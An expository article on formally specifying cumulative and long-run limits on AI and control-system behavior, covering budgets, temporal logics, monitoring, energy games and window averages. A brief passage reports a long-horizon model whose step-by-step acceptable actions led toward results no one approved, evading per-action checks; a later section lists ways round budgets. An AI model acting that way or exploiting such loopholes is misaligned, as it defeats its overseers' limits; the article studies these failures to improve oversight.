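# Formal specification of cumulative and long-run properties of AI behavior

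## Rules for single steps and properties of whole runs

A formal specification states what a system must or must not do, in terms exact enough for a program to check. Engineers write such specifications for aircraft controllers, robots and medical devices, and researchers have proposed them for AI systems too. The simplest ones set a condition on each step, such as no payment above 500 euros or no speed above 30 kilometres an hour. Other limits make sense only for a whole stretch of behavior. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which is about systems that learn by trial and reward, gives the example of an electric car that has to reach a charging station on the energy in its battery. This limit applies to the total energy the car uses, so it can't be checked by looking at each kilometre separately. Totals, averages and frequencies over a stretch of behavior are called its cumulative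 and long-run properties.

The distinction matters more as AI systems work for longer without supervision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Many safeguards for AI assistants check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI found that such checks did not track where the long-running model's sequences of actions were heading. Each step could look acceptable while the sequence led toward a result that no one would have approved. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it grows and can pause the session for the user to examine.

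OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity and restored limited access. This is a developer's account of its own product, without detection rates, and OpenAI acknowledges that a replay does not always reproduce the misbehavior. The account is therefore better evidence that single-action checks fall short than that the monitor is good enough. OpenAI also does not define which trajectories count as violations in terms an outsider could check, which a formal specification would have to do.

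Casper and Mindermann (2026) share OpenAI's concern. Their research agenda, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors, notes that some harmful tasks break down into subtasks that are each harmless. The agenda's companion report on AI agents calls for continued assurance during operation that an agent's accumulated state and actions still satisfy the properties its developers validated before release.

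### Runs, costs and policies

A *run* is the whole sequence of a system's states and actions, finite or infinite; papers also call it a trace or a trajectory. For a robot that fetches goods in a warehouse, the run is everything the robot does from the moment its owner switches it on. A state might be its position and battery charge, and an action might be "drive to aisle 4". A *prefix* is the part of a run observed up to some step, such as the robot's first morning. If a system never stops, an observer only ever sees a prefix of its run. In *Runtime Verification*, lecture notes on checking systems while they operate, Bollig (2026) writes a run as an infinite word in which each letter lists what is true at that step, so the prefix of length k is the first k letters.

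A *cost* is a number assigned to each step to measure harm or resource use, such as 1 for every crate the robot drops. A *policy* is a rule for choosing a system's next action, such as "go to the charger when the battery is below 20 percent, otherwise fetch the next item". A *Markov decision process* is a model in which the probability of each possible next state is known and depends only on the present state and action. For example, if the robot turns on a wet floor, it skids with probability 0.02, regardless of what it did before.

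Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use these notions to set out seven common ways of constraining a policy. One of them is a *per-step rule*, a condition on each step alone. It requires

E[c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξₜ for every step t,

where c(sₜ, aₜ) is the cost of taking action aₜ in state sₜ, ξₜ is the limit for that step, and E is the average over all the runs that the policy can produce. The most popular formulation puts the limit on a sum instead:

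E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξ,

with a factor γ below 1 that makes later costs count for less.

A per-step rule limits the sum only weakly. If every step may have an expected cost of 1, then N steps may have an expected total of N, so the permitted harm grows as long as the system keeps running. Holding the expected total to 1,000 over a million steps would require a per-step limit of 0.001, which would forbid even one isolated step with an expected cost of 1. A budget, which is an upper limit on the sum itself, lets the system choose how to distribute the costs across steps.

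In the definition that Wachi and colleagues use, a policy depends only on the current state. Its actions therefore can't depend on how much of a budget has already been spent unless the designer adds the running total to the state. This is called state augmentation.

### "Always", "eventually" and "until"

Temporal logics are formal languages for statements about the order of events in a run. Most build on a few operators. "Always" (written G, for "globally") means a condition holds at every step, as in "the robot never hits a person". "Eventually" (F, for "finally") means it holds at some step, now or later, as in "the robot gets back to its charger". "Until" (U) joins two conditions, as in "the brakes stay on until the loading door is shut". In the standard reading, this requires the door to shut at some point and the brakes to be on at every step before that.

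The operators can be nested. Bollig calls a system diagnosable if it always holds that, when an error occurs, the observer eventually knows that it occurred. "Eventually" is a weak requirement because it sets no deadline. In one of Bollig's examples, the observer learns of every error, but for any given delay there is a run in which the observer needs longer. The three operators also cannot add up quantities. A formula can state that no crate ever falls, or that after each fall someone eventually comes to clean up, but a limit on the total weight of broken goods over a year requires a richer language.

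Rules for single steps and properties of whole runs also differ in whether a finite record can refute them. One collision refutes "the robot never hits a person", but no finite record refutes "the robot gets back to its charger", since it may still do so later. *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) draws the same distinction between "nothing bad happens" and "something good will eventually happen", which computer scientists call safety and liveness.

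### Model checking and monitoring

*Model checking* uses an algorithm to check whether every run of a model satisfies a specification. Given a model of the warehouse and of the robot's control program, a model checker either confirms that no sequence of orders leads to a collision or returns a run in which one happens. *Monitoring* checks one actual run as it happens, for example with a program that tracks the robot and raises an alarm at the first collision.

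Model checking covers all possible runs of a model of the system, while monitoring checks a single run of the system itself. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a report by a European research network on runtime verification, notes that model checking therefore seems at first sight to give the stronger guarantee. However, an abstract model may allow runs that the real system never produces, or leave open choices that only the real run will settle, and Bollig warns that a verdict reached in advance can then mislead. A black-box system, one without any reliable model, can only be checked by observing its runs.

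A monitor has three possible verdicts: true, false and "?". Bollig describes a system that sends a routine signal for some time, then sends either a signal r or an error exactly once, and then sends the routine signal forever. The monitor checks whether the system never produces an error. While only routine signals arrive, the verdict stays at "?". An error changes it to false. The signal r changes it to true, but only because the monitor uses a model of the system in which no error follows r. Without that model, the verdict would stay at "?" for as long as no error occurred.

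### Guaranteed-safe AI and the reach of a proof

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of safety-critical AI systems should have to supply a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a sound bound on the probability of failure. They say tests alone cannot provide this guarantee, because testers may miss a failure and because the situations a system meets in use drift away from those tested.

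Their proposal has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change its surroundings. For each state and action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next, because the right probabilities are sometimes unknown. The *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. Formally, it is a function that gives each pair of a policy and a world model a value between 0 and 1. The *verifier* is an algorithm that computes or estimates this value. In the warehouse, the world model would cover the floor, the robot's brakes and how people walk about. The specification could be the probability that the robot hits nobody in a year, and the verifier would have to show that this probability is at least, say, 0.999. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no guarantee at all, to level 10, a proof that people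 can read and check, and they want level 8 or higher.

Since the specification takes in a whole policy, nothing restricts it to single steps. Dalrymple and colleagues name probabilistic temporal logics as one option and hyperproperties, which are properties of a set of runs taken together, as another. They do exclude scores without an upper bound, on the ground that a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely, which takes away the pressure to optimise further. A limit on total harm meets that condition, and "as much total benefit as possible" does not. (They use "safety" for the most important requirements in general, which is broader than the formal sense of a property that a prefix can refute.)

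A proof of this kind establishes only the properties written in the specification. For example, a proof that the expected damage at every step is at most one euro is still valid for a robot that does one euro of damage at each of a million steps, because the specification sets no limit on the total. The choice of what to measure also matters. Harm is hard to define, so designers use proxies that are easier to measure. A proxy that tracks harm closely in ordinary conditions may stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the proxy, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

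The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, this lower bound is about 0.37. One remedy they suggest is to deploy a system for a limited period and verify it again before the next. Another is to monitor it for signs that the model no longer fits, with a backup controller where a sudden stop would be dangerous, as in a moving car.

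One objection is that the world is too complex for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not show that the resulting bounds will be tight enough to use. Such bounds would matter most for frontier systems, the most capable AI systems of the day, but according to Casper and Mindermann, current methods cannot give strong assurance about how those systems behave.

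### The five test runs

This section compares specifications by applying each one to the same five simple cost sequences. Steps are numbered from 0, and all five sequences satisfy the per-step rule that the expected cost of each step is at most 1.

| Test run | Cost | Highest expected cost of any step |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.01 at every step | 0.01 |
| Early burst | 1 at steps 0 to 999, then 0 | 1 |
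| Late burst | 1 at steps 10,000 to 10,999, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Thinning | 1 at steps 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on (the square numbers), otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Rare harm | 100 with probability 0.0001 at each step, independently, otherwise 0 | 0.01 |

In the steady run, a low level of harm continues indefinitely. The two bursts contain the same thousand harmful steps, but in the late burst they come after 10,000 harmless ones. In the thinning run, harm never stops, but the distance from one harmful step to the next keeps growing: 1 step, then 3, then 5, then 7.

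Rare harm has the same expected cost per step as steady, 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01, although nearly all of its steps have zero cost. It describes a way of generating runs rather than a single run, so two systems that follow it will do harm at different steps, and one may go a long time without doing any. It obeys the per-step rule only because that rule limits expected cost. Wachi and colleagues also list a stricter version, in which the cost of each step must stay within the limit with probability 1. With a limit of 1, rare harm breaks the stricter version, while the other four runs still obey it.

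## Cumulative budgets and running balances

Under a per-step rule, steady, thinning and rare harm can go on doing damage for as long as the system operates. A budget of B requires instead that

c₀ + c₁ + … + cₖ ≤ B for every step k.

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) requires the running total of costs to stay within budget at every step with probability 1. Its example is a car's fuel tank, since a car can't drive on fuel it will buy later or on the fuel it has on average. If costs are never negative, the running total never falls, so a check at the end of the run catches any violation that checks at each step would have caught, but later. Refuelling counts as a negative cost, and with negative costs a run can exceed its budget partway through and still end within it.

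### Putting the budget into the state

McMahan and Zhu prove that a policy that doesn't know how much it has spent can do arbitrarily worse than one that does, because it must either stay cautious throughout or risk an overdraft. State augmentation supplies the missing number:

1. Replace each state s by a pair (s, b), where b is the budget left. The run starts with b = B.
2. After an action with cost c, lower b by c.
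3. In the state (s, b), remove every action that could cost more than b.
4. Find the best policy among the remaining actions, with any ordinary planning or learning method.

Step 3 turns the limit on the whole run into a per-step rule based on an action's worst possible cost rather than its average cost.

An action that fits within the remaining budget can still lead to a dead end. The warehouse robot might use up the last of its budget driving into an aisle that it can't leave without breaking something. In step 4, the robot then has to plan ahead to avoid the aisle. Dead ends disappear if the system can always do something that uses none of the budget, such as standing still, and *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) assumes that it can. The paper treats the budget separately from dangers such as collisions. These depend on what happens around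 the robot, so a forklift may hit it even if it stands still and stays within its budget.

Augmentation makes the model larger. With B = 100 and costs in whole numbers, b can take 101 values, so a model with 1,000 states grows to 101,000. The steady run has costs of 0.01, which requires 10,001 values of b and about ten million states. With separate budgets, the numbers of possible values multiply, so two budgets of 100 with whole-number costs, such as one for damage and one for noise, give 10,201 combinations.

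McMahan and Zhu measure this growth by the number of different running totals a system can reach. They also prove that finding the best policy under a budget is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. This is true even with one state and two actions, because the task contains the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit. In their experiments, with costs drawn at random between 0 and 1, the exact method took about a minute for a run of 15 steps. A version that rounds costs down to a grid handled 100 steps in about two seconds. Rounding down lets the true total exceed B by a small known amount. A designer who can't accept any excess can subtract that amount from the budget before planning, but may lose some performance.

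### The test runs with a budget of 100

| Test run | Total harm without a budget | First step that B = 100 forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | no limit | 10,000 |
| Early burst | 1,000 | 100 |
| Late burst | 1,000 | 10,100 |
| Thinning | no limit | 10,000 |
| Rare harm | no limit | the step after the first harm, on average step 10,000 |

Each run exhausts its budget after exactly 100 units of harm. The thinning run does so at step 10,000, because 10,000 is the hundredth square number. It may then continue with its harmless steps, but the steady run has none and must stop.

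Rare harm is the run most sensitive to the exact budget, because each of its steps could cost 100. The budget allows it to run until the first harm and then forbids all further steps. With B = 99, the other four runs would stop a little earlier, but rare harm could not take its first step. A monitor that only adds up costs after they occur would let it start, then report an overdraft of 1 after the first harm. McMahan and Zhu show that budgets that hold with probability 1 generally have such jumps, where a tiny change in B can sharply reduce the best performance that any policy achieves.

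### Limits on the average run and limits on every run

Most research on safe learning uses the weaker limit on the expected sum of costs. Solving a *constrained Markov decision process* means finding the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep this sum at or below B. Researchers usually cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book for this model. The limit is much easier to handle because it applies to an average over runs. There is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, if it may choose its actions partly at random, and probabilistic model checkers can compute the expected sum with expected-cost operators.

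Expected total harm can meet a limit even when some runs exceed it. Over 10,000 steps, rare harm has an expected total of 100 units, which exactly meets a limit of 100. About 37 percent of such runs cause no harm, another 37 percent cause 100 units, and the remaining 26 percent cause 200 or more.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) instead aims to keep every run within budget. The method adds the remaining budget to the state and imposes an infinite penalty as soon as it falls below zero. Any policy with a finite expected penalty therefore has zero probability of exceeding the budget. The method changes the learner's environment, not the learning algorithm, so it works with many existing algorithms. A designer can also change the budget after training by starting the policy with a different value of b.

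Sootla and colleagues compared the method with algorithms that limit the expected sum. When balancing a double pendulum, the expected-sum algorithms learned to keep the sum low from some starting positions and let it grow large from others, which kept the average within the limit. On a simpler task, swinging a single pendulum upright, every test run of the augmented policies stayed within the budget, while some runs of the other algorithms exceeded it.

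However, these results do not establish that the policies stay within budget with probability 1. Sootla and colleagues tested their policies on 100 runs, and even 100 runs without a violation would be compatible with a violation rate of almost 3 percent. Training also requires a finite penalty in place of the infinite one. On a harder task, in which a robot drives to a goal around an unsafe area, a few runs exceeded the budget. The proof applies to an optimal policy, which training only approximates, and does not cover violations during training.

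*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) is a later method that also adds a budget to the state, but it guarantees only that the average cost over runs stays within the original limit. It allows an action if the lowest expected cost from there on fits into the remaining budget. Subtracting actual costs from the budget works when chance plays no part, but otherwise an unlucky move can leave the system in a state where even the lowest expected cost exceeds the remaining budget. The method therefore uses a "soft" balance, which sets the budget after each move to the lowest expected cost from the new state plus the slack the system had before, adjusted for discounting. The budget grows after bad luck and shrinks after good luck, so a single run may exceed the original limit.

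Their results fit this reading. In each of three groups of benchmark tasks, the average cost was between 57 and 81 percent of the limit. But on one task the average was 79 percent with a spread of 210 percentage points, so some individual results must have been far over the limit.

### Balances that benefits can refill

An *energy objective* counts gains as well as losses. Each step has a weight w, positive for a gain and negative for a loss, and the system starts with a credit v₀. The requirement is that the balance never falls below zero:

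v₀ + w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ ≥ 0 for every n.

*The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games* (Velner, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2012) treats the problem as a game on a graph. The system chooses some moves, an opponent representing the environment chooses the others, and the system must keep its balance at or above zero whatever the opponent does. The *unknown initial credit problem* is to decide whether some starting credit makes this possible.

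*Energy mean-payoff games* (2019) states that, without an opponent, a sufficient initial credit exists exactly when the system can reach a loop whose gains at least cover its losses. If one lap of the warehouse drains 30 units from the robot's battery and the charger then restores 40, the robot can repeat this loop forever. Its initial credit only has to cover the trip to the loop and the 30 units drained before the first recharge.

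The test runs contain only losses, so for them an energy objective with a credit of 100 is equivalent to a budget of 100. If the credit is not fixed in advance, both bursts pass, because 1,000 units are enough for either. Steady and thinning fail with every finite credit, and rare harm does too with probability 1.

With a single balance, this problem is equivalent to a question about long-run averages. *The Fixed Initial Credit Problem for Partial-Observation Energy Games is Ack-complete* (2015) restates the result that if the system can't observe the full state, no algorithm solves the unknown-credit problem in every case. With a fixed credit, an algorithm exists, but its running time can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. For programs with a call stack, *Infinite-State Energy Games* (2014) shows that both versions are undecidable, even with full information. This kind of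 verification therefore suits small models in which the system can see the whole state, and most software agents don't fit such models. Monitoring is far easier because it only requires tracking the balance of the current run.

Signed balances also have a problem that plain budgets don't, because they let benefits offset harm. If the warehouse robot earns 0.01 for useful work and does 0.01 of damage at each step, its balance never changes, although the damage grows without limit. Similarly, a system that starts with a credit of 1,000 could use it all on an early burst of damage, earn 1,000 units of benefit through later work, and then cause another burst. Such offsetting is appropriate for fuel or money, but it is harder to defend when one person suffers the harm and someone else receives the benefit.

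*Net* accounting subtracts benefits from harms, and *gross* accounting adds up the harms alone. The difference has practical consequences for learning algorithms, which usually train over many episodes. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives formulas for both. Written in terms of costs, with Cₖ for the expected cost of episode k and b for the limit per episode, they are

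net violation = Σₖ (Cₖ − b),
gross violation = Σₖ max(Cₖ − b, 0).

If the cost limit is 10 per episode, and five episodes have a cost of 20 and five have a cost of 0, the net violation is 0 because the episodes under the limit offset those over it. The gross violation, which counts only the amounts over the limit, is 50. Proofs about a popular family of algorithms long covered only net violation. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) do not consider such offsetting safe in practice, and they give an algorithm with a bound on gross violation. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out that an algorithm with a guarantee only on net violation could be unsafe in half of its episodes.

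Net accounting remains in use because it makes the mathematics easier. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) add a signed total to the state, so that a surplus from careful steps can offset later violations. They prove that, with high probability, the net violation after T steps grows no faster than roughly √T. The harm in the thinning run grows at this same rate, so a guarantee of this form would not rule it out. Storing the signed total also requires a large grid, with about four million values for 10,000 steps.

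A cap on the balance is a partial remedy. *Average-energy games* (2015) analyzes systems whose energy must stay between zero and an upper bound U, as in a battery. If the balance can't rise above 100, the system can do at most 100 units of harm in a row, even after a million units of benefit. It can still alternate between benefit and harm forever, and only a limit on gross harm prevents that.

### Privacy loss as a budget with a proof

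A budget presupposes that costs add up. In differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much published statistics reveal about individuals, this is a theorem. A randomised procedure M for answering questions about a database has a privacy loss of at most ε if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible answers and any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record. With ε = 0.1, the presence of one person's record can raise the probability of any answer by at most about 11 percent.

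Suppose the procedure answers two questions, with losses ε₁ and ε₂. The record changes the probability of the first answer by a factor of at most e^ε₁, and the probability of the second answer, given the first, by a factor of at most e^ε₂. The probability of both answers therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε₁ · e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁+ε₂), so the losses add. This holds even if someone chooses the second question after seeing the first answer.

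A *privacy filter* applies the rule as questions come in. It tracks the total loss so far and rejects any question that would take the total over the limit. With a limit of 1 and a loss of 0.1 per question, it allows ten questions and rejects the eleventh. More refined composition theorems allow more questions under the same limit, but with a small probability that the bound fails.

Nobody has proved anything comparable for most other harms. A robot that blocks one of a building's two fire exits causes a nuisance, but blocking both endangers everyone inside, which is far worse than two nuisances. A budget that deducts the same amount for each blocked exit doesn't reflect this difference. The designer can fix this by making the deduction depend on which exits are already blocked, but only for combinations that someone has thought of.

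### Budgets for AI agents

Developers already set budgets for AI agents, mostly for money. Microsoft's TokenOps, a cost-control system from 2026, limits what an agent spends on calls to language models. Developers usually enforce spending limits with gateways, which process one request at a time and count it against an account key. But an agent can make hundreds of cheap requests under several keys in one run, and a monthly cap may take effect only after an expensive run has finished.

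TokenOps labels every request with its run and adds the cost to a shared ledger. Before each request, a small program outside the model reads the run's total. At about 80 percent of the budget, the program switches to a cheaper model or shortens the prompt. If the next request's worst-case cost would exceed the remaining budget, it limits the output length or halts the run, as in step 3 of state augmentation. The shared ledger is essential because in an early version, two agents each kept their own count and could together spend $4 under a $2 cap.

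In 27 trials, Microsoft found that with TokenOps the average cost of a run fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the number of runs finishing within the cap rose from 18 to 26. The baseline had no limits, so the trials do not show how much better TokenOps does than a simple cap on each run. The default setting allows small overdrafts because, to save time, it reads a local copy of the ledger and updates the shared one after each request, so agents working in parallel can briefly spend the same money. A stricter setting reads the shared ledger before every request.

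### Ways around a budget

A budget limits only what someone measures. TokenOps could hold a run to two dollars while the agent deletes a customer's files, because deleting files uses few tokens. Microsoft says its system can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Goodhart's law also applies. If the robot's budget limits broken crates but not scratched walls, the robot may scrape along the walls under the best policy to keep the crates safe.

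Budgets that reset each session have a different weakness because they don't limit total harm across sessions. If every session of 10,000 steps gets a new budget of 100, the steady run uses exactly 100 per session and never has to stop. If sessions last 100 steps instead, the budget allows the whole early burst, as ten sessions with 100 units of harm each. The formal counterpart is the recharge game, in which actions drain a balance and certain moves refill it to a fixed capacity. *Limit Your Consumption! Finding Bounds in Average-energy Games* (2015) analyses such games. Keeping the balance above zero limits the harm between two refills but not the total.

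The loophole is most serious when the system can open new sessions itself. To close it, the ledger has to belong to something that outlasts a session, such as the deployed system, the user or, in differential privacy, the database. The same problem arises one level up in TokenOps, where a task spread over ten runs gets ten run budgets. TokenOps also offers budgets for a type of agent or a group of users. Even the monthly cap that Microsoft criticises is useful here as a second limit.

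A budget also allows a system to use everything at once, as the early burst does when it uses all 100 units in the first 100 steps. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes also limiting each action based on the remaining budget and time. The simplest such rule divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left. With 100 units for 10,000 steps, the first action can use at most 0.01 units, which blocks the early burst immediately and allows the steady run. But unused budget accumulates, so the burst can still happen at the end. If the system does no harm for 9,900 steps, it can use 1 unit in each of the last 100. A fixed limit on how much each step or hour can use would prevent this, but it would also block some actions that use a lot at once but fit within the budget.

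Finally, someone has to choose B. The size of the tank determines B for fuel, but choosing B for harm means deciding how much harm is acceptable, and the mathematics can only show what follows from that decision. Solving the augmented model shows how well the system can do its job under a given B, which tempts a developer to raise B until it no longer constrains the system. With B = 1,000, for example, the budget would never interrupt either burst.

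## Long-run averages and the harm they allow

A budget eventually stops any system that keeps doing harm, even one that does as little per step as the steady run. An owner who wants the warehouse robot to work for decades may prefer to limit how fast harm builds up. The usual way to do this is to limit the long-run average cost per step, also called the *mean payoff*. After n steps the average is

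Aₙ = (c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ₋₁) / n,

and the long-run average is the limit of Aₙ as n grows without end.

### When the average never settles

This limit does not always exist. Suppose the robot alternates between careful and careless phases. It does no harm in steps 0 to 9, one unit of harm at every step from 10 to 99, none from 100 to 999, one unit per step from 1,000 to 9,999, and so on. Its average harm per step is 0.9 after 100 steps, 0.09 after 1,000 and 0.909 after 10,000, and it keeps swinging between about 0.09 and 0.91.

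Mathematicians therefore use two limits that always exist when costs are bounded. The *upper limit* (lim sup) is the highest value that the average keeps returning to or coming arbitrarily close to, and the *lower limit* (lim inf) is the lowest. For this robot they are 10/11 and 1/11. A rule that caps the lower limit at 0.1 would accept the robot, although it does harm at every step of phases that last longer and longer. A cap on harm should therefore apply to the upper limit. Most papers on the subject use payoffs, which should be high, instead of costs, which should be low, and for payoffs the cautious choice is the lower limit.

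### Why a finite stretch of harm does not count

Suppose a run begins with k steps that cost C in total, and let Sₙ be the total cost of the next n steps. The average over all of them is

(C + Sₙ) / (k + n) = C / (k + n) + (Sₙ / n) · n / (k + n).

As n grows, the first term goes to 0 because C is fixed, and the factor n / (k + n) goes to 1, so only the average of the later steps remains. The long-run average therefore doesn't depend on what happens in the first k steps, however large k is.

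This property is called *prefix independence*. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) defines it by two conditions. A run that satisfies the requirement must still satisfy it if we remove steps from the start, and also if we add steps there. "The robot never hits a person" meets only the first, because adding a collision at the start would violate it.

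| Test run | Total harm | Average after a million steps | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | no limit | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Early burst | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Late burst | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Thinning | no limit | 0.001 | 0 |
| Rare harm | no limit | about 0.01 | 0.01 with probability 1 |

All five runs satisfy a limit of 0.01, and bursts and thinning both satisfy even a limit of 0. The thinning run contains about √n harmful steps among its first n, so its average is about 1/√n, which goes to 0 while the total grows without bound. After a million steps, its average exactly equals that of the bursts, so the average does not show whether the harm has stopped or continues.

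The average so far also reacts less as a run gets longer. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, note that for values between 0 and 1, step t can change it by at most 1/t. A burst of 1,000 harmful steps raises the average to 0.09 if it follows 10,000 harmless steps, but only to 0.001 if it follows a million. Because a system can change its behavior after any number of steps, no monitor can determine the long-run average from a finite prefix of its run without assumptions about the system.

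### What averages are good for

Averages suit systems with no natural end. If one controller causes 0.01 units of harm per step and another causes 0.5, both totals grow without limit, but the first controller's average is fifty times lower. Prefix independence can also be useful. A new robot may drop more crates during its first week of calibration than in any later week, and the owner may want to assess how it works afterwards without counting that week.

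There are also good algorithms for averages. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski proved that when an opponent controls the environment, as in the games of the previous section, the system has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so a designer doesn't have to add a running total to the model. Velner and colleagues report that, despite much research, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for these games, but some algorithms work well when the numbers in the model are small. The problem is easier when known probabilities replace the opponent. According to Gaba, an algorithm can then find, in polynomial time, a policy with the highest expected average among those that keep the average above a threshold with probability 1.

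Long-run averages are prefix-independent, which means that costs over any finite initial period don't affect them. An algorithm can therefore first find the states from which the system can guarantee a good average, and then add every state from which it can certainly reach one of them. For the same reason, a policy can be optimal for the average and still do great damage before settling into a harmless routine.

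### Averages and energy balances

For a single quantity, some starting credit is enough for an energy objective exactly when the system can guarantee a long-run average of at least 0. One direction follows from a short calculation. If a credit v₀ keeps the balance from falling below zero, the weights of the first n steps add up to at least −v₀, so their average is at least −v₀/n, which goes to 0 as n grows.

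For the other direction, suppose a policy with finite memory guarantees an average of at least 0. Then the opponent can't bring about a loop with a net loss, because repeating it forever would push the average below 0. Any net fall in the balance must therefore come from steps outside complete loops. If there are N combinations of state and memory content, there are fewer than N such steps, so a credit of N · W is enough when no step loses more than W. With 100 combinations and losses of at most 30 per step, that is 3,000.

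The thinning run has an average harm of 0 and yet uses up every finite credit. A system with finite memory in a model with finitely many states can't produce such a run. If chance plays no part, the system eventually repeats a loop, so its harm either stops or recurs at a steady rate. If chance plays a part, its harm still does one or the other with probability 1. For such a system, a proof that the average harm is 0 therefore implies that the harm eventually stops. The proof doesn't imply this for a system that keeps learning and makes the same mistake less and less often, since its memory can keep growing.

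When a system has several quantities to maintain, such as battery charge and a separate account for each customer, requirements on averages and requirements on balances are no longer equivalent. Velner and colleagues prove that finite memory is always enough to keep several balances at or above zero. In any successful run, the system must eventually return to an earlier state with every balance at least as high as before. It can then repeat what it did after the first visit.

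Achieving several long-run averages at once can require infinite memory. In a version of one of their examples, a robot serves two halls. Each step in a hall earns 2 points for that hall and none for the other, and moving between halls takes one step that earns nothing. A robot with finite memory that serves both halls repeats a fixed cycle and loses a fixed share of its time to moving, so its two averages add up to less than 2. If the robot instead stays n steps in each hall and keeps increasing n, the share of its time spent moving approaches zero and both averages approach 1, but customers in each hall wait longer and longer for it to return.

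If the robot makes every stay so long that it dwarfs all the time before it, the upper limit is 2 for both halls, the same as if the robot were always in both, while the lower limit is 0 for both. A specification that used upper limits for payoffs would rate this robot as perfect.

The more cautious choice is also harder to verify. With lower limits for several payoffs, or a mixture of lower and upper limits, deciding whether the system can meet them all is coNP-complete. A "no" answer therefore has a short proof, in this case a simple policy for the opponent, but no known algorithm is fast in every case. The problem is also coNP-complete for several energy balances with unknown credit, and for several averages when the players have finite memory. If all the limits are upper limits, the problem is no harder in principle than for a single average, because the system can work on one quantity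 at a time.

### Requiring a good average within a window

Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2013), in *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows*, add a deadline to the average. Their example is a server that handles requests of two priorities. A good long-run average still allows some requests to wait arbitrarily long, whereas a *window mean-payoff objective* requires an acceptable average within a bounded number of steps. For costs, with a limit ξ and a maximum window length ℓ, the condition is that

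for every step i there is a length j ≤ ℓ with (cᵢ + … + cᵢ₊ⱼ₋₁) / j ≤ ξ.

A harmless step meets this condition at once, with j = 1. A harmful step meets it only if enough harmless steps follow soon after to bring the average down. If ξ = 0.01 and ℓ = 10,000, the robot can do one unit of harm at each of 100 consecutive steps, as long as the next 9,900 are harmless.

The condition has two versions. The *direct* version requires it to hold from step 0, while the other requires it to hold only from some step on, which makes it prefix independent again. The table shows the results of both versions on the test runs, with ξ = 0.01 and ℓ = 10,000.

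| Test run | Long-run average at most 0.01 | Windows from some step on | Windows from step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | passes | passes | passes |
| Early burst | passes | passes | fails |
| Late burst | passes | passes | fails |
| Thinning | passes | passes | passes |
| Rare harm | passes with probability 1 | fails with probability 1 | fails with probability 1 |

Either burst would need a window of 100,000 steps to pass. Rare harm fails because one harm of 100 units uses up the allowance for 10,000 steps, and there is about a 63 percent chance of another harm within that time. Thinning passes because its harmful steps are soon far enough apart.

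The direct version also limits total harm. A run that satisfies it splits into consecutive windows, each with average harm of at most ξ. The last window may still be open, but it can't contain more than ξℓ units of harm. The total after n steps is therefore at most ξ(n + ℓ), or 10,100 units after a million steps in this example. The direct version limits bursts but still lets harm accumulate forever at the permitted rate.

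The direct version is simple to monitor. When a window first reaches an acceptable average, every window that started later has also reached one by then. The monitor therefore needs only one running sum, which it resets each time the average becomes acceptable, and it raises an alarm if more than ℓ steps pass without a reset.

Model checking can also be easier with windows than with plain averages. When an opponent controls the environment, Chatterjee and colleagues give an algorithm for a single quantity whose running time is polynomial in the size of the model and the window length. If the designer requires only that some finite window length works, the problem is at least as hard as for plain averages. If any length works, a length of (|S| − 1)(|S| · W + 1) does, where |S| is the number of states and W the largest weight. With 100 states and weights up to 10, this comes to 99,099 steps,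 which may be too long to be a useful guarantee. With several quantities, the problem takes exponential time in the worst case for a fixed window length and is harder still for an unspecified one.

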